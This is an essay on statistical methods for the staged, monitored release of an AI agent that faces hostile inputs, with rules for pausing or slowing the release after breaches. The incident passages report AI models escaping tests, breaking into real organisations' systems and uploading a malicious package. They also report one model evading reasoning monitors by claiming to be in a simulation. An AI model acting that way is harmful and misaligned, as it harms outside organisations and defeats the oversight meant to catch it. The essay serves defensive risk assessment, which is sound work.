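The even odds that Littlewood and Strigini found for another clean period of the same length also apply to hostile encounters, if the operator starts from a uniform prior. To see why, imagine drawing p as a random number between 0 and 1, then drawing another such number for each encounter. An encounter ends in a breach if its number is lower than p. All n encounters are clean only if p is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, 2n encounters are all clean with probability 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

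P(next n clean, given n clean) = (n + 1) / (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

After 171 clean units, the fleet has a 172/343, or 50.1%, chance of getting through another 171 without a breach. A company that doubles its total exposure at every stage faces a roughly even chance of a breach each time, however long its clean record. The fleet's stages each add only a third to its total exposure, so each has about a 75% chance of staying clean. But the chance of getting through all nine stages before full exposure without a breach is 73/961, or 7.6%. There will probably be a breach during the rollout, so the plan needs to include what happens after one.

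Better odds require a stronger belief before testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an engineer who needs even odds of a million hours without a failure but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can justify a complete prior. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that uniform and Jeffreys priors can be dangerously optimistic for rare failures because they add unjustified assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference, the approach behind the worst-case mean of x + y − xy, needs only part of a prior and assumes the worst case for the rest.

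Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a single belief, the probability P₀ that the system has no relevant fault and will never fail. They prove that in the worst case the remaining probability all sits at one failure rate, q. After n clean demands, the chance that the next m are clean too is then

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n]

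The worst q is an intermediate value, because a system with a high q would almost certainly have failed already and one with a very low q will do little harm. When m equals n and P₀ is 50%, the worst q is about 0.88/n. Even then, the chance of another clean run of the same length is 83%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. If P₀ is 90%, the chance is 97%.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use this result to plan the release of self-driving vehicles. They define a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation for which the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level. For a 95% chance of no accident, an assessor needs a P₀ of 82% to continue for a further period as long as the clean record, 92% for one five times as long, and 95% for one 100 times as long. At 100 times, nearly all the confidence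 comes from the original belief.

In the example of early road tests, the horizon is three times the record. The developer runs one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. Those 13 clean car-months support another 39, which the nine cars use up in 4.3 months.

A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If the horizon is five times past operation and the number of vehicles is constant, one clean year supports five more. If the number of vehicles grows steadily from zero, total operation grows with the square of time, and one clean year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. Use of an AI agent can grow faster still. If total use doubles every quarter, the horizon stays at log₂ 6, or about 2.6, quarters however long the agent has been in use.

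The method suits systems that could plausibly have no faults. Bishop and colleagues recommend it for simple machines in controlled places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for early operation. An agent that reads email from strangers is more like the car. An operator could more reasonably apply the method to the restrictions around the agent, for example by assigning a 90% probability to the claim that a session without payment tools can't move money.

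Even strong beliefs based on expensive checking can be wrong. The first version of the control system for the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as further examples.

The horizon also depends on the failure probability staying constant and on future operation resembling past operation. A single failure proves that p isn't zero and removes all the confidence that was based on believing it was. This is reasonable for a crane that should never have an accident, but a fleet whose budget allows for some breaches needs a method that still works after the first one.

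*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts that tests are independent, conservative confidence in a bound can rise as clean tests accumulate, reach a maximum and then fall towards zero. This can happen because tests would also produce a very long clean run if each result mostly repeated the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence can't fall this way if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults.

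### Breaches that nobody notices

A stage without reported breaches may still have had some. If monitoring detects a share d of breaches, the zero-breach bound needs the same correction as for graders who miss breaches:

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If the graders of the original test missed nothing, the correction applies only to the fleet's 99 encounters in deployment. Three clean quarters would lower the bound from 4.1% to 1.7% if monitoring detected every breach, but only to 3.6% if it detects 10% of them. The operator also has to know that the encounters took place. If one session in 100,000 is hostile, rather than one in 10,000, the first stage adds about two encounters to the record instead of 24.

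In July 2026, Anthropic found serious breaches that had long gone unnoticed. It searched its records because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that the test had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

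The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but anyone who had counted such incidents before July would have reported zero. Anthropic, the partner that built the tests and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had all failed to notice them. The models ran without the usual safeguards and were trying to break into computers as part of the test, so six in 141,006 is not a breach rate for any product.

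The July review missed an incident too. In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found transcripts that its search had overlooked, including one of a break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Catching four out of four gives a 95% lower bound of 47% on the share of such incidents that the scan detects. That bound assumes the four are typical, which they may not be, since the same partner built the tests that produced them.

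Operators can estimate d more precisely by planting simulated breaches in their logs. If monitoring catches 30 out of 30, the lower bound on d is 90%, though real breaches may be harder to spot.

Detection may also be worst for the breaches that cause the largest losses. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the records of the earlier incidents. They missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model had written that it was in a simulation. An operator should therefore estimate d separately for severe breaches and wait for a review of the logs before calling a stage clean. The January incident took about seven months to discover, longer than two of the fleet's stages.

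### Checking the bound every day

Operators with live data check the bound far more often than testers do. Repeated checks can make an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, as happens when testers extend a test after a failure, but not if the release ends at the first breach. In that case, the bound can be too low only if the release runs past a certain length without a breach, and the chance of that is at most 5% however often operators check.

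The problem starts when the release continues after a breach, because every new count gives the bound another chance to be too low. If p is small and the operator recalculates the Clopper-Pearson bound after every encounter until the sixth breach, the bound has about a 13% chance of being too low at some point. If the operator never stops, the bound is certain to be too low eventually.

A confidence sequence solves this. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each observation, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. At 95%, the chance that any interval ever misses the true value is at most 5%. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) explains that analysts can check the results continuously and stop whenever they like without weakening this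 guarantee.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a proposed breach probability, m, at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the operator can reject any m against which the gambler reaches $20. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) credits this method to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

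A gambler who bets everything on "no breach" multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m) after each clean encounter. The money reaches $20 when (1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives the ordinary zero-breach bound. But the first breach leaves the gambler with nothing. Keeping half the money in reserve raises the bound somewhat but leaves money to bet after a breach.

For breach counts, a simple version divides the 5% chance of error among the possible counts. The operator uses 2.5% while there are no breaches, 1.25% after the first, 0.625% after the second, and so on. However often the operator looks, the probability that the bound for a given count fails is at most that count's share, so the total never exceeds 5%.

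| Breaches in 720 independent units | Ordinary 95% bound | Bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.415% | 0.511% |
| 1 | 0.66% | 0.88% |
| 2 | 0.87% | 1.24% |

With the second kind of bound, the fleet's three stages shrink from 24, 32 and 43 hostile encounters to 20, 25 and 32. That reduction seems worth accepting for a plan that doesn't fail at the first breach.

### What resets the evidence

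A clean record applies to the agent that produced it, with the tools it had and the attacks it faced. A new model version can change the breach probability in every kind of session. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 5 in July 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. The fleet's plan takes nine quarters to reach full exposure, so an operator who adopted every new model and discarded the old evidence each time would never complete it.

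New tools and permissions make new breaches possible and can raise severity. If an agent gains the ability to make payments, its earlier record contains no evidence about payment fraud, however many clean encounters it includes. Repairs can also reduce reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad one can reduce it. They add that only a long period of operation without a failure seems to justify confidence in a fix.

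When someone publishes an attack, the agent stays the same but the mix of attacks it faces changes. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, study how to adjust a bound when the mix in operation differs from the mix in testing. If no kind of attack becomes more than twice as common as it was in the record, the average breach probability at most doubles, and so does its bound. There is no such limit for an attack that was never in the record.

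Discarding all the old evidence is wasteful if the change probably didn't make things worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of that evidence an assessor can keep when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of all situations. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% sure, for each season, that the chance of failure per situation is at most one in 10,000.

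The car then completes 200 summer situations without a failure. The assessor's conservative confidence that its failure probability is at most one in 1,000 is 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter situations. Those winter situations raise confidence about as much as 120 more summer ones would. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

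Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues changed only the surroundings and left software updates for later work. The same discount still gives a rough idea of how much smaller the next stage might have to be if the operator changes models after three clean stages. If the new model passes the original 72 scenarios and the 99 deployment encounters count at 12%, the operator has about 84 units and a bound of 3.5%. Under the original rule, the next stage could include 28 hostile encounters, compared with 57 if the model had stayed the same. The 12% comes from one example about cars, so an operator would need its own evidence that the new model is no worse, such as results for both models on the same new attacks.

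### Rules to set before release

The people responsible for a release should decide in advance what will make them expand, narrow or pause it. Once a breach has happened, they have a reason to explain it away.

| Event | Response | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stage, confirmed by a review of the logs | Expand to the exposure that the new bound allows | Add the new encounters, discounted for missed breaches |
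| One breach that costs less than $100,000 | Stop expanding, find the method and recalculate the exposure | Keep the record and count the breach |
| A second breach by the same method, or any breach above $100,000 | Pause every session with the permissions involved | Start again for that method after the fix |
| A working attack becomes public | Remove the permissions it needs until the agent passes a test against it | None for that attack |
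| New tool or permission | Introduce it in a small share of sessions | None for breaches through that tool |
| New model version | Repeat the tests and return to a smaller stage | Keep only the share agreed beforehand |
| Monitoring misses more than 20% of planted breaches | Stop expanding and improve the monitoring | Recalculate the bound with the lower d |

Under the second rule, the operator can keep the agent running after a breach, but the release slows down. If the fleet has one breach by the end of its three smaller stages, which total 149 units, the bound valid at every look is 4.2%. The next stage can then include 23 hostile encounters, slightly more than the first stage did, so the operator loses about three quarters of progress.

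Anthropic responded to its own incidents with a quick pause and a gradual restart. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day the review found suspicious transcripts, one day before it identified the three incidents. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training later resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until people could review them, and others had to wait for a better monitor.

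In a deployed fleet, some of these rules have to take effect automatically. If an attacker sends 200 messages in one morning, a quarterly review comes too late. The operator can let software suspend a permission as soon as monitoring flags a breach that used it, and require a person to approve restoring it.
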